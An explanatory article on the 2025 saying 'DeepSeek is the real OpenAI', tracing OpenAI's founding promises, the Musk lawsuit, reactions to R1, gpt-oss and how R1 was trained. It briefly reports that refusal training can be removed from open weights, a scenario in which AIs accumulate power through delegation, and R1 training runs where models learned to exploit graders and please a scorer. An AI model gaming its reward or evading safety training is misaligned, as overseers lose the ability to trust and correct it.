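# "DeepSeek is the real OpenAI": the 2025 saying and how far it holds

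## What OpenAI promised and how it changed course

The saying "DeepSeek is the real OpenAI" (the Chinese tag is 真正的OpenAI, "the real OpenAI") spread in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained to write out a long chain of steps before it answers. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 and published a paper on how it had trained the model. People who repeated the saying meant that DeepSeek was keeping a promise of openness that OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had made at its founding and then dropped. That claim about OpenAI's past is only partly right.

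### What "open" can mean for an AI model

Training a language model produces weights, the numbers the model needs to run. A model has open weights if anyone may download them, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model privately, alter it or train it further. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in his review *On DeepSeek's r1*, quoted a developer who had a compressed version of the full R1 running on two Apple desktop computers.

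People can use a closed model only through its maker's app or paid interface. One example is OpenAI's o1, the model that most people compared with R1. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $60 per million output tokens for o1. Users of R1 could read its whole chain of thought, which OpenAI did not allow with o1.

Open source AI is a stricter standard, and a disputed one. It also requires the training code, and either the data or detailed information about it. Journalists tend to use the term more loosely. Goldman's Fortune article *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source*, published the week after R1 came out, called R1 open-source because users could access its code and weights, but also mentioned that DeepSeek had not released the training data. By the stricter standard, R1 is only an open-weight model.

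### The founding statement

OpenAI introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company. Its stated goal was to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, without needing to earn a financial return (OpenAI, 2015). It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code, share any patents with the world, and collaborate freely with other institutions. Sam Altman and Elon Musk were the co-chairs, and the backers had committed $1 billion.

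Read literally, this promise is weaker than the saying implies. OpenAI committed only to encouraging publication, and its list of things to share includes neither weights nor the phrase "open source". By releasing R1's weights, DeepSeek did more than OpenAI had offered in that text.

The founders' statement on OpenAI's website now expresses the hope that AI will be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the press release on the day it came out for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. In that copy the phrase ends "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), published a day later, has the same ending. The original therefore almost certainly included a safety condition that has since dropped off OpenAI's own page. The omission is odd, because "safely"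 would help OpenAI's case by showing that the founders did not promise to spread AI regardless of the risks.

People who say that OpenAI abandoned its "original mission" may have any of four things in mind:

- open publication, meaning papers, code and patents that anyone can use;
- non-profit control, so that no shareholder has a claim on the direction of the work;
- broad benefit, in the sense that people in general gain from AI, whoever owns it;
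- safety, which the founders raised when they wrote of the damage human-level AI could do "if built or used incorrectly".

An organization can keep one of these promises and break another. A company with shareholders can publish everything it does, and a charity can keep its methods secret because it fears misuse. A closed product with a free version may reach far more people than published weights that few can afford to run. DeepSeek's admirers were mostly talking about open publication, while OpenAI responds by pointing to broad benefit and safety. Much of the argument between those admirers and OpenAI's defenders comes from this difference.

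### How OpenAI became less open

The first sign of a retreat came early, in private emails. On 17 December 2015, six days after OpenAI was announced, the blog Slate Star Codex published an essay on whether AI should be open. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's laboratory DeepMind, emailed a link to it and asked for counter-arguments. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, gave Musk his view of the essay in an email on 2 January 2016, which the archive Internal Tech Emails has put online.

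Sutskever argued that a laboratory that open-sources everything could make it easy for an unscrupulous person with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build an unsafe AI from the published work. His argument applies if AI goes through a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump to far greater ability, and if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one. He concluded that OpenAI should "start being less open" as the technology came within reach. He said the "open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup".

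In the second half of the sentence about not sharing the science, which VentureBeat printed in full, Sutskever added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and perhaps the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". This is awkward for OpenAI because it suggests that three weeks after the founding, a senior figure already valued open publication partly as a way to hire researchers and expected to give it up later.

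In *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, a post from March 2024, OpenAI (2024) said its leaders realised in early 2017 that human-level AI would take vast amounts of computing power, costing billions of dollars a year. By its account, the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else. In late 2017 the founders, including Musk, agreed that they needed a for-profit company but could not agree on who would run it. Musk wanted majority equity, initial control of the board and to be chief executive. He then proposed a merger with his car company, Tesla, and left in February 2018. OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019.

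The change in publishing is harder to pin to a day. William Falcon, the chief executive of Lightning AI, whose software helps people train and run open models, told Goldman that OpenAI had "gone dark" about its research since the release of ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022. By March 2024 OpenAI was describing its openness almost entirely as access to products. It pointed to a free version that hundreds of millions of people used, and to customers such as a Rhode Island healthcare provider that had rewritten its surgical consent forms with GPT-4 so that a sixth-grader could read them. "Open-source contributions" got a passing mention. (OpenAI did release open-weight models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025.)

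OpenAI says that none of this broke a promise. It argues that its mission was always for everyone to benefit, that the founders knew from the first weeks that they would share less as the technology grew stronger, and that Musk had agreed in writing. This is a strong answer to Musk but a weaker one to the public, who could read the announcement, with its talk of papers, code and shared patents, but not the email in which Sutskever explained what "open" meant. OpenAI published that email eight years later, in reply to a lawsuit.

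Critics add that secrecy was good for business. Falcon thought that the United States would probably be further ahead in AI if OpenAI had gone on sharing, "but, of course, OpenAI would not have been as big a company". Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, told Goldman that a company selling closed models needs a clear lead in scale, speed, cost or usefulness, and that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had no durable one. On that view, a company that publishes its methods gives away what little lead it has. OpenAI's own history gives the critics some support, because much of it concerns the cost of keeping up with Google. But fear of misuse and fear of Google were both reasons to stop publishing, so the decision to stop cannot by itself show which motive counted for more.

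### The safety case against open weights

In 2016 Sutskever was worried about a technology that did not yet exist. Nine years later Mowshowitz applied a similar worry to R1, writing in a heading that open weights are unsafe and that nothing can fix this.

The argument starts from the fact that once people have copied a model's weights, the developer cannot recall them, patch them or cut off a user. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away, which Mowshowitz called trivial. The developer also cannot stop others from making the model more capable. His example was R1, which DeepSeek built on an earlier open-weight model, V3. Mowshowitz accepted an estimate that this extra step had cost perhaps $2–3 million in computing. If that is right, a laboratory that publishes an ordinary model has more or less published the reasoning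 version too. Some of the people who download it will want to run scams, attack computer networks or build weapons, and a few will, as a joke, tell it to improve itself or take over the world.

Mowshowitz did not think that R1 was capable enough for the worst of this, and told readers not to panic. In his view, everyone is safe for now because the models are too weak, but that will change if they keep improving. He pointed out that DeepSeek's declared mission is to build human-level AI and release it. DeepSeek's willingness to release its models, which admirers praised, was what alarmed him most about the company.

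He also criticized the idea behind the 2015 announcement, that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and widely distributed. He argued that distributing power empowers humans only as long as they are the most capable actors. If everyone has an AI system more capable than people, competition pushes each owner to hand over more and more decisions for fear of falling behind. Eventually the AIs hold the power, even if nobody wanted that.

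Mowshowitz described the standard reply from defenders of open release as the "good guy with an AI" theory, which holds that if well-meaning people have better models and more computing power than criminals, they can defend against whatever criminals try. He answered that this works only if defence is not much harder than attack, and if the well-meaning side has a lead, is willing to use it and never loses it. Falcon replied to Goldman that open collaboration drives progress, and that China would have been "just as far ahead" whether or not OpenAI had kept publishing. Reuven Cohen, a Toronto developer who called OpenAI "by far, the most closed in every way possible", said open-source programmers had been reverse-engineering o1 for months.

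That is a fair point against keeping methods secret, since other people found them anyway. It is a much weaker point against Mowshowitz, who objects to releasing a finished, very capable model that nobody can take back. Whether he is right depends on how dangerous the models become and how well defences keep up, and R1 could not settle either question.

### Musk's lawsuit

The complaint that OpenAI no longer deserved its name predates DeepSeek's fame. Musk first sued in February 2024, almost eleven months before R1, and his lawyers wrote that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Musk was a weak advocate for open publication, since he had agreed to less openness with his "Yup" in 2016 and owned a competitor, xAI, by the time he sued. As the case went on, it focused less on publication and more on non-profit control.

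The version of Musk's lawsuit that went to trial, filed in federal court in August 2024, accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, said they had used a charity to build a business for themselves. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over the building and sells the Picassos. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a non-profit forever, and that Musk had sued because he could not get control of it.

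After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, nine jurors took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that Musk had sued too late. The law gave him three years to file, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). OpenAI argued that this period had begun long before he sued, since his direct donations ended in 2017 and the for-profit arm was created in 2019. Musk dated the breach to 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and, he said, OpenAI dropped its cap on investors' profits. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

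OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision "substantive" and took it as proof that Musk had held the claims back as a weapon against a competitor. Molo stressed that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust". He is right on that narrow point, because The Decoder (2026) reported that the jurors had answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promise. Even if Musk had won, the ruling would have been about who may profit from a charity, not whether OpenAI owed anyone its research, code or weights.

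Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, though according to Fortune (2026) the judge suggested that he might find it hard to win. A week after the verdict, Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*, reported that Musk's lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase in the same court over his antitrust claims. In late November 2026 the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), still described the California case as one Musk had lost. The next trial between the two sides is in a separate case, in which Musk's companies X Corp and SpaceXAI accuse OpenAI and Apple of conspiring to monopolise the market for AI chatbots. Apple settled in September, and a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, will hear the case against OpenAI in March 2027.

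## Who called DeepSeek the real OpenAI, and how OpenAI responded

Within a day of R1's release, many people online were saying that OpenAI had dropped its founding promise. Sixteen months later, the Oakland jury did not decide whether it had.

### The first uses

DeepSeek released R1 on the evening of 20 January 2025. By the next day, the Chinese technology press was quoting a popular comment from users: "这，才是真正的OpenAI" ("now this is the real OpenAI"). R1 was free and seemed to match the version of o1 that came with a $200-a-month ChatGPT plan. Other users called DeepSeek 东方的OpenAI ("the OpenAI of the East"). Unlike the first compliment, this one used OpenAI as the standard of success, with no criticism of the company.

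Jim Fan, a research scientist at the American chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that a non-US company was "keeping the original mission of OpenAI alive", which he described as truly open frontier research that empowers everyone. He added that this made no sense, but that the most entertaining outcome is often the most likely. He also joked that a laboratory can make an impact through rumours of superintelligence "achieved internally" or a mythical "Project Strawberry", or by simply dumping its raw algorithms and learning curves. Strawberry had been OpenAI's code name for o1.

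Within a day of Fan's post, on 27 January, Deutsche Welle's Chinese service translated his sentence about OpenAI's mission in *苹果应用商店下载量超越ChatGPT，DeepSeek究竟何方神圣？* (2025), an explainer on DeepSeek, and used it to illustrate R1's permissive licence. The Chinese business news service Yicai quoted Fan the same day, but it used his praise for DeepSeek's publication, that it "spills all the training secrets", and left out the comparison to OpenAI. Reuven Cohen, the Toronto developer, told Goldman that the moment was deeply ironic.

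The bluntest English version is a comment on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In *DEEPSEEK NIUBI* (the second word is crude Chinese slang for "awesome"), the user jacknotexists wrote, "DeepSeek is the real OpenAI, while OpenAI has become ClosedAI." The comment has no visible date, and nobody has established who said this first. The pun is obvious enough that several people probably made it independently.

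The idea behind the saying is slightly older than R1. When DeepSeek released V3 at the end of 2024, admirers mostly praised its ability and efficiency. An article on the Chinese-language site Wenxuecity (2025) reported that people in Silicon Valley were calling the company a "mysterious force from the East" (东方神秘力量), and that V3 had used an eleventh of the computing power of Llama, the open-weight model from Facebook's owner, Meta. But one commenter in a forum discussion, evidently about V3, already expressed most of the idea, remarking that the future of open AI, as opposed to "open but actually closed" AI, now depended almost entirely on Chinese companies. It seems unlikely that the saying was in popular use as early as the V2 model of spring 2024, since *DeepSeek* (Schneider, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of Chinese reactions for the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that people in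 China's own AI community rarely mentioned the company before December 2024.

### What people were praising

Researchers mostly praised DeepSeek for publishing its work. Lin Lüqiang, a co-founder of the Chinese open-source association 开源社, said that a model on its own is a black box and that a proper open release needs a technical report. Lin thought DeepSeek was still keeping some things back but gave it credit for its attitude. Fan went further and treated openness as the future of the whole field. In another post about DeepSeek, he wrote that AI would not be "canned genies controlled by a 'safety panel'" and described earlier talk of limiting open models by the computing power behind them as Silicon Valley hubris. Of the four promises that people read into OpenAI's founding, Fan clearly had open publication in mind, and he was dismissive of the one about safety.

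Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was just as pleased, but he said the lesson was that open-source models were overtaking proprietary ones. DeepSeek had built on other people's published work, such as Meta's Llama and its programming library PyTorch, and had published its own work in turn, so "everyone can profit from it", as Yicai quoted him. On this reading, open research deserves the credit, and it hardly matters that the company is Chinese. LeCun was in effect defending his employer's strategy, since Meta was the best-known Western publisher of open weights. Still, his point doesn't fit the saying well, because if openness belongs to a community whose members borrow from one another, no single company can be the "real" OpenAI.

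The low price attracted many users. DeepSeek charged developers 16 yuan (about $2.20) per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1, and its app was free. On 26 January the app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded on Apple's US App Store. The app's popularity is weak evidence that people cared about openness, because most of them would have been just as happy with a free closed app of the same quality.

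Chinese commentators often focused on DeepSeek's importance to China rather than on which companies publish their work. Feng Ji, whose studio made the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, called DeepSeek an achievement that shapes the "national destiny" (国运). Zhou Hongyi, chairman of the security company Qihoo 360, described it as a key member of a Chinese "Avengers Team" that would counter American dominance in AI. Schneider and colleagues also recorded that the state newspaper China Daily celebrated a "historical moment" when a Chinese model passed ChatGPT in the United States.

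The two kinds of praise did overlap. One of the first Chinese articles to translate Fan's post followed it with a line about a Chinese company fulfilling the "mission" of catching up with and overtaking OpenAI, although Fan had meant a mission of open research. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made a similar shift. Schneider and colleagues compared two interviews with him and found that the later one, given after V2, had less idealism about sharing core innovations and more about proving to Chinese engineers that a domestic team could do "hardcore innovation". Kevin Xu, an investor who follows Chinese open-source companies, discussed this tension between cosmopolitan and national motives in *DeepSeek*, a ChinaTalk podcast episode.

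### The argument over data

Some of the people who built closed models reacted badly to the enthusiasm. A few days after R1 became a craze, the OpenAI programmer Steven Heidel wrote on X that Americans "sure love giving their data away to the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party) in exchange for free things. *OpenAI Developer Seethes at Success of DeepSeek*, Landymore's article for the technology site Futurism, describes the backlash that followed. Readers attached a correction to the post: "DeepSeek can be run locally without an internet connection, unlike OpenAI's models." Heidel then posted again, urging people to use the model only on their own machines.

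Heidel was describing DeepSeek's app, while the readers were describing the model's downloadable weights. Questions typed into the app went to DeepSeek, but anyone who downloaded the weights could run the model offline without sending data to anyone. Heidel was right about most users, because they were using the app, which had reached the top of Apple's chart, and few households could run the full model, a 404-gigabyte download. Much smaller versions ran on a laptop, but those were other models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. The readers were right that R1 came with a private option, which o1 did not.

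"Unlike OpenAI's models" was slightly too sweeping, since OpenAI had published the weights of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 and those of Whisper, which transcribes speech. But it was true of every OpenAI model that people were comparing with R1. Open weights matter even to people who distrust the company that made them, because they can run the model themselves. The exchange went badly for Heidel because his own employer didn't offer users that option for its comparable models.

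### Were the posts genuine?

Others doubted that the enthusiasm was real. On 24 January Neal Khosla, who runs the AI health company Curai, called R1 a Chinese state "psyop" and an attempt to make American AI unprofitable. Reddit users then began to accuse DeepSeek or the Chinese government of astroturfing, which means faking grassroots support. Know Your Meme's *DeepSeek* (2025), which records the jokes and quarrels by date, lists accusations on several forums between 25 and 29 January. One meme mocking the flood of praise drew more than 1,700 upvotes. Moderators locked another thread, in which many commenters blamed Chinese bots. These users were relying on an impression that too many cheerful posts had suddenly appeared, but a popular free product would produce the same pattern.

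Two firms looked for firmer evidence. One of them, Graphika, which analyses online influence campaigns, found that Chinese state and pro-China accounts had promoted the launch. Reuters reporters Paul and Nellis (2025) wrote in *Chinese state-linked accounts hyped DeepSeek AI launch ahead of US stock rout* that diplomats, embassies and state media had pushed coverage of R1 on X, Facebook, Instagram and two Chinese platforms. This is good evidence of state promotion but poor evidence of astroturfing, because an embassy posting under its own name is not pretending to be an ordinary fan. The accounts' message also differed from the saying, since they were promoting the idea that DeepSeek threatened American dominance.

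The other firm, Cyabra, did look for fake people. Its *DeepSeek Hype Fueled by Fake Profiles* covered 41,864 profiles that discussed DeepSeek between 21 January and 4 February. Cyabra judged 3,388 of them fake, or 8%. On X the share was 15%, which Cyabra called double the usual rate for social media. That implies a usual rate of about 7 or 8%, so the excess was on X and the whole sample looks fairly ordinary. Cyabra also said that 44.7% of the fake profiles were created in 2024 and tied this to DeepSeek's launch, although R1 did not appear until January 2025. The firm sells this kind of detection, so it had a commercial reason to find a campaign.

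Some of the praise was probably fake, and the Chinese state certainly joined in. But neither firm's finding was about the claim that DeepSeek was the real OpenAI, and Fan, LeCun and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who called R1 "a profound gift to the world", were well-known people posting under their own names.

### What OpenAI said and did

After DeepSeek released V3, Sam Altman posted that it is easy to copy something already known to work, which Chinese readers took as a jab at the company. He was warmer about R1, calling it impressive, "particularly around what they're able to deliver for the price", and saying it was invigorating to have a new competitor. He also promised that OpenAI would deliver much better models and "pull up some releases", and offered more computing power as its answer to DeepSeek. *DeepSeek Lemon It's Wednesday*, a commentary that reprinted the posts,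 expressed concern that the promise of earlier releases meant OpenAI intended to go faster and take fewer precautions.

On Friday 31 January, during a question-and-answer session on Reddit, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" in how open it was about its technology. According to *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025), an AFP report in Fortune, he also conceded that the company needed a new open-source strategy. This was an unusual thing for the head of OpenAI to say, and it went beyond the company's official position that its mission had never required it to share its science. But the admission was about strategy, and Altman did not say that OpenAI had broken a promise.

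At the end of March he announced that OpenAI would release an open model within several months, its first open language model since GPT-2. OpenAI released it on 5 August 2025 as gpt-oss, in two sizes of roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), according to Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025). Kevin Xu wrote that day in the newsletter Interconnected that OpenAI had finally earned the "Open" in its name, though he thought the bar was rather low. He later added tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, which found that the larger gpt-oss was the most capable American open-weight model, and that it was more efficient than R1 but less capable.

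### Did DeepSeek cause the change?

Xu wrote that "there is no question that DeepSeek pushed OpenAI to be more open," and supported this by comparing gpt-oss with R1. Both had licences that let people do almost anything with the weights. OpenAI had hidden o1's chain of thought, partly for fear that competitors would train on it, but gpt-oss showed its reasoning in full, as R1 did. Both companies also published some of the software around the model, although DeepSeek had published far more. Xu also criticised both companies for advertising the computing time for the final training run as if that were the whole cost.

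The resemblance does not prove that DeepSeek influenced OpenAI, and Xu's account offers other explanations for some of it. He noted that by August companies were building AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, and that customers wanted to see each step an agent took. That demand alone could have persuaded OpenAI to show the reasoning. Alibaba, another Chinese company, already used the same licence as gpt-oss for its Qwen models.

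People in the industry whom Goldman interviewed in the spring thought DeepSeek had less influence on OpenAI's planned model. Naveen Rao, of the data company Databricks, did not see the model as a big reaction to DeepSeek. He thought value was moving from models to the systems that businesses build on them, and that OpenAI wanted to reach customers who would not use its cloud service, such as a bank that keeps its data in-house or a factory with no internet connection. Rowan Curran, an analyst at Forrester Research, similarly argued that Google, unlike OpenAI, could already serve a client from the data centre down to a laptop, because it sold a closed model, Gemini, and gave away a smaller open one, Gemma. Altman also targeted Meta, mocking the clause in Llama's licence that required very large companies to get separate permission and promising that OpenAI would do nothing so "silly".

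These are sensible commercial reasons, but most of them were not new. Banks already wanted to keep their data in-house in 2024, and Meta had been giving Llama away for years, yet OpenAI had not released an open language model since 2019. The change came in January 2025, when a Chinese competitor published a model about as good as o1. OpenAI had argued that open releases would help Chinese firms improve their own models, but that argument became much weaker once a Chinese firm was giving away a model that good.

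OpenAI itself also cited competition with China. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote when announcing the open model that a balance of open and closed models was necessary "for U.S.-led democratic AI to prevail over CCP-led authoritarian AI". Fortune's Chinese edition translated the part about balance but omitted the reference to the Communist Party. A year after R1, OpenAI was still warning that China might produce another "seismic shock", according to The Star's *OpenAI expects another ‘seismic shock’ from China* (2026).

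OpenAI probably already had reasons to release an open-weight model, and DeepSeek probably led it to do so sooner and on more generous terms. Altman's remark came eleven days after R1's release, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether it would have released gpt-oss anyway a year or two later.

### Where things stood in late 2026

OpenAI did not release open-weight models regularly after gpt-oss. In October 2025 it published a variant, described in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), that sorts messages according to a safety policy the developer writes. Whisper also remains available. In August 2026, OpenAI was still using the year-old gpt-oss-120b for the speed tests of its own chip reported in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*. The newest entries on OpenAI's list of releases, from late September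 to early November 2026, are GPT-6 models and an image generator, none of which it describes as open-weight. OpenAI now appears to publish a modest open model alongside a much stronger closed business.

The saying came back in October 2026. On 20 October DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to spread users' requests efficiently across its chips. The next day the technology outlet APPSO celebrated the release in 凤凰网's *DeepSeek把自家“印钞机”开源了，这才是真的OpenAI* (2026), whose headline means "DeepSeek has open-sourced its own money printer; this is the real OpenAI". "Money printer" referred to income of $38 per chip per hour, even at DeepSeek's cheapest rates. The article argued that earlier open releases had included the weights, but that the methods for running them profitably had remained trade secrets. People had used the phrase in January 2025 for a model and a paper, and APPSO now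 applied it to the software behind the business as well.

A day later the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网) used the full sentence as a headline, and the article appeared on other portals that afternoon as 凤凰网's *DeepSeek才是真正的OpenAI* (2026), 中华网's *DeepSeek才是真正的OpenAI* (2026) and 华尔街见闻's *DeepSeek才是真正的OpenAI*. The article offered little evidence for the headline. A blogger in India had replied to DeepSeek's announcement with "Real OPEN AI" and a video mocking Altman, and a developer in Bangladesh had said that DeepSeek might have contributed more than any other company to open language models. The article mostly collected foreign compliments for Chinese readers, so its praise for openness was again also an expression of national pride.

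American coverage of the same release focused more on money. *DeepSeek Dials Up the Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic* (Wright, 2026) discussed the release in the context of the rising cost of AI for businesses. It gave the example of the consulting firm Accenture, which had told many employees to spend no more than $29 a month on Anthropic's Claude. The October headlines called only DeepSeek the "real OpenAI", but Guancha also described a cartoon that gave credit to Chinese companies more generally. In the cartoon, drawn by a European AI worker, American companies keep their models for a circle of friends while Chinese companies make theirs cheap enough for everyone.

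## What DeepSeek published and what it withheld

DeepSeek earned its reputation for openness by publishing R1's weights and paper, but it withheld the training data and most of the training code. As a result, nobody outside the company can repeat the training from the start.

### R1 beside o1 and gpt-oss

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1. DeepSeek's researchers posted the paper in January 2025 and later expanded it for peer review, adding much of the detail about data and costs. In September, *Nature* published a shorter account, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The table compares what DeepSeek has published about R1, including the expanded paper, with what OpenAI published about o1 and gpt-oss.

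| | R1 | o1 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Yes | No | Yes |
| Base weights | Yes | No | No |
| Licence for the weights | MIT | None | Apache 2.0 |
| Architecture | Yes | No | Yes |
| Training method | In detail | In outline | In outline |
| Failed attempts | Yes | No | No |
| Training code | No, only code for running the model | No | No |
| Pre-training data | No | No | No |
| Fine-tuning data | Samples | No | No |
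| Reinforcement learning environments | A description and samples | No | No |

The row on base weights concerns models that have learned to predict text but have not been trained to chat or reason. DeepSeek also published V3-Base, the base model it started from, so another laboratory can try a different way of teaching it to reason. Nobody can do that with gpt-oss, because OpenAI released only the finished models.

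R1's code and weights are almost certainly both under the MIT licence. DeepSeek, which grants the licence, calls R1 "an open-source model under the MIT License" in its paper. Five days after the release, Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, reported that the code had the standard MIT licence but that the weights had a custom one whose open-source status was in doubt. The custom licence was probably the one for V3, which DeepSeek had released a month earlier.

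### How DeepSeek taught a model to reason

One way to produce a reasoning model is to train it to imitate worked solutions written by people. DeepSeek's main finding was that these solutions are largely unnecessary if the base model is good enough and a program can check the answers.

The researchers showed this with an experimental model, R1-Zero. They gave V3-Base questions in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and told it to write its reasoning before its answer. The model made 16 attempts at each question. A program then gave each attempt one reward for a correct answer and another for following the format, but none for the reasoning itself. It checked answers against a reference solution or by running the model's code on test cases.

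Training then made the model more likely to write the kind of thing it had written in its better attempts. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), judges each attempt against the others at the same question. If attempt *i* earns the reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, its "advantage" is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

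Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, and the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If 12 attempts are right, each right one has an advantage of only about 0.6. The model therefore learns most from rare successes on hard questions. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the model, and penalises it for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself. Unlike PPO, an older method, GRPO doesn't need a second model of similar size to predict the rewards, which saves a lot of memory and computing.

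Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to go back and check its own work, although nobody had shown it how. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, the researchers went back to V3-Base and added more stages:

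1. They fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable solutions, which human annotators and V3 had rewritten from R1-Zero's output.
2. They repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward cost a little programming ability.
3. They had the resulting model answer a large set of questions and threw away the wrong or messy answers. They then fine-tuned V3-Base again on the 600,000 or so that remained, plus about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks.
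4. They ran a final round of reinforcement learning in which other models also scored answers for helpfulness and safety. They used those scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because with more of them the model learned to please the scorer without improving.

The finished R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, against 79.2% for o1.

DeepSeek published useful accounts of its failures, which companies rarely do. It had tried rewarding each step of the reasoning, but it was hard to define a step or tell whether one was correct, and the model learned to exploit the grader. A search method inspired by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, struggled because text has far more possible continuations than a board game. Reinforcement learning on DeepSeek's two smallest models also failed. Training small models on R1's answers worked better. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the AIME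 this way, compared with 47.0% through its own reinforcement learning.

The enlarged paper also puts the cost of turning V3-Base into R1 at $294,000, assuming a chip rents for $2 an hour. That figure excludes V3 itself, preparatory experiments on a smaller model, and salaries. It is still far below the estimate Mowshowitz had accepted for the same step, which strengthens his warning about publishing base models.

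### Did DeepSeek give away all its secrets?

Jim Fan, a scientist at Nvidia, said that DeepSeek "spills all the training secrets". The usual reply is that it disclosed almost nothing about its reinforcement learning environments, meaning the tasks and automatic graders a model practises on. That was largely true when Fan wrote, but it is less true now, because the expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* lists 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 problems from programming competitions, 8,000 real software bugs, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems.

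It also explains how DeepSeek made some of the graders, in enough detail that a competent team could copy the procedure. Two of the competition websites DeepSeek used do not publish their tests, so the researchers had an older model, V2.5, write programs that generated new ones. They threw out any test that a known correct solution failed and kept those that caught known wrong solutions.

An outside lab could not copy DeepSeek's questions and graders. In the enlarged paper, DeepSeek promises to release the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data "to the public at xxx", with a placeholder where the address should be. In Nature, Guo and colleagues offered only "data samples". The published figures are also inconsistent. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on 32 questions each, or about 333,000 in all, which the researchers count as 1.6 passes through the data. That implies a set of about 208,000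 questions, more than twice the number of reasoning questions they list.

With GRPO, the model learns nothing from a question if all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, because every score then equals the mean. Training therefore requires questions that the model can sometimes answer and graders that it cannot fool. The researchers concluded that the key was "hard reasoning questions, a reliable verifier, and sufficient computational resources". Fan was right about the method, since DeepSeek explained how to use all of these. But he was wrong about "all", because DeepSeek released only samples of the questions and did not publish its graders.

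DeepSeek did not publish its pre-training data or the program that trained R1. The code released with R1 runs the model but does not train it, and in February 2025 DeepSeek published only some of its lower-level training software. Hugging Face started a project called Open-R1 to rebuild the missing training code and data.

DeepSeek has disclosed that V3-Base was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English, but not which pages and books. Blankvoort and Dingemanse suspected that DeepSeek withheld this deliberately, because carefully filtered data was its main advantage and keeping it private let the company publish its techniques without much fear of a stronger competitor. That seems plausible. The e-books suggest another motive, since publishing a list of copyrighted books would invite lawsuits.

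### Three attempts to measure openness

Blankvoort and Dingemanse assessed how open DeepSeek's release was in its weights, data, code, documentation, licence and means of access. They called it "at best 'open weights', not open source". They judged it slightly more open than Meta's Llama and far less open than OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. They also objected that DeepSeek's reports had not been peer-reviewed, though R1's since has been.

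On the index's list of 27 August 2026, gpt-oss is 61st of 123 entries, R1 is 66th and DeepSeek's later V3.2 is 74th. It is odd that gpt-oss ranks ahead, given how much more DeepSeek disclosed about its methods, though the list doesn't show how large the gaps are. R1 may have lost some credit because of the mistake about the licence. OpenAI's speech model Whisper ranks much higher, at 20th. Skywork-OR1, at 15th, also ranks as more open than R1. Another company built it from the weights of one of the small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers.

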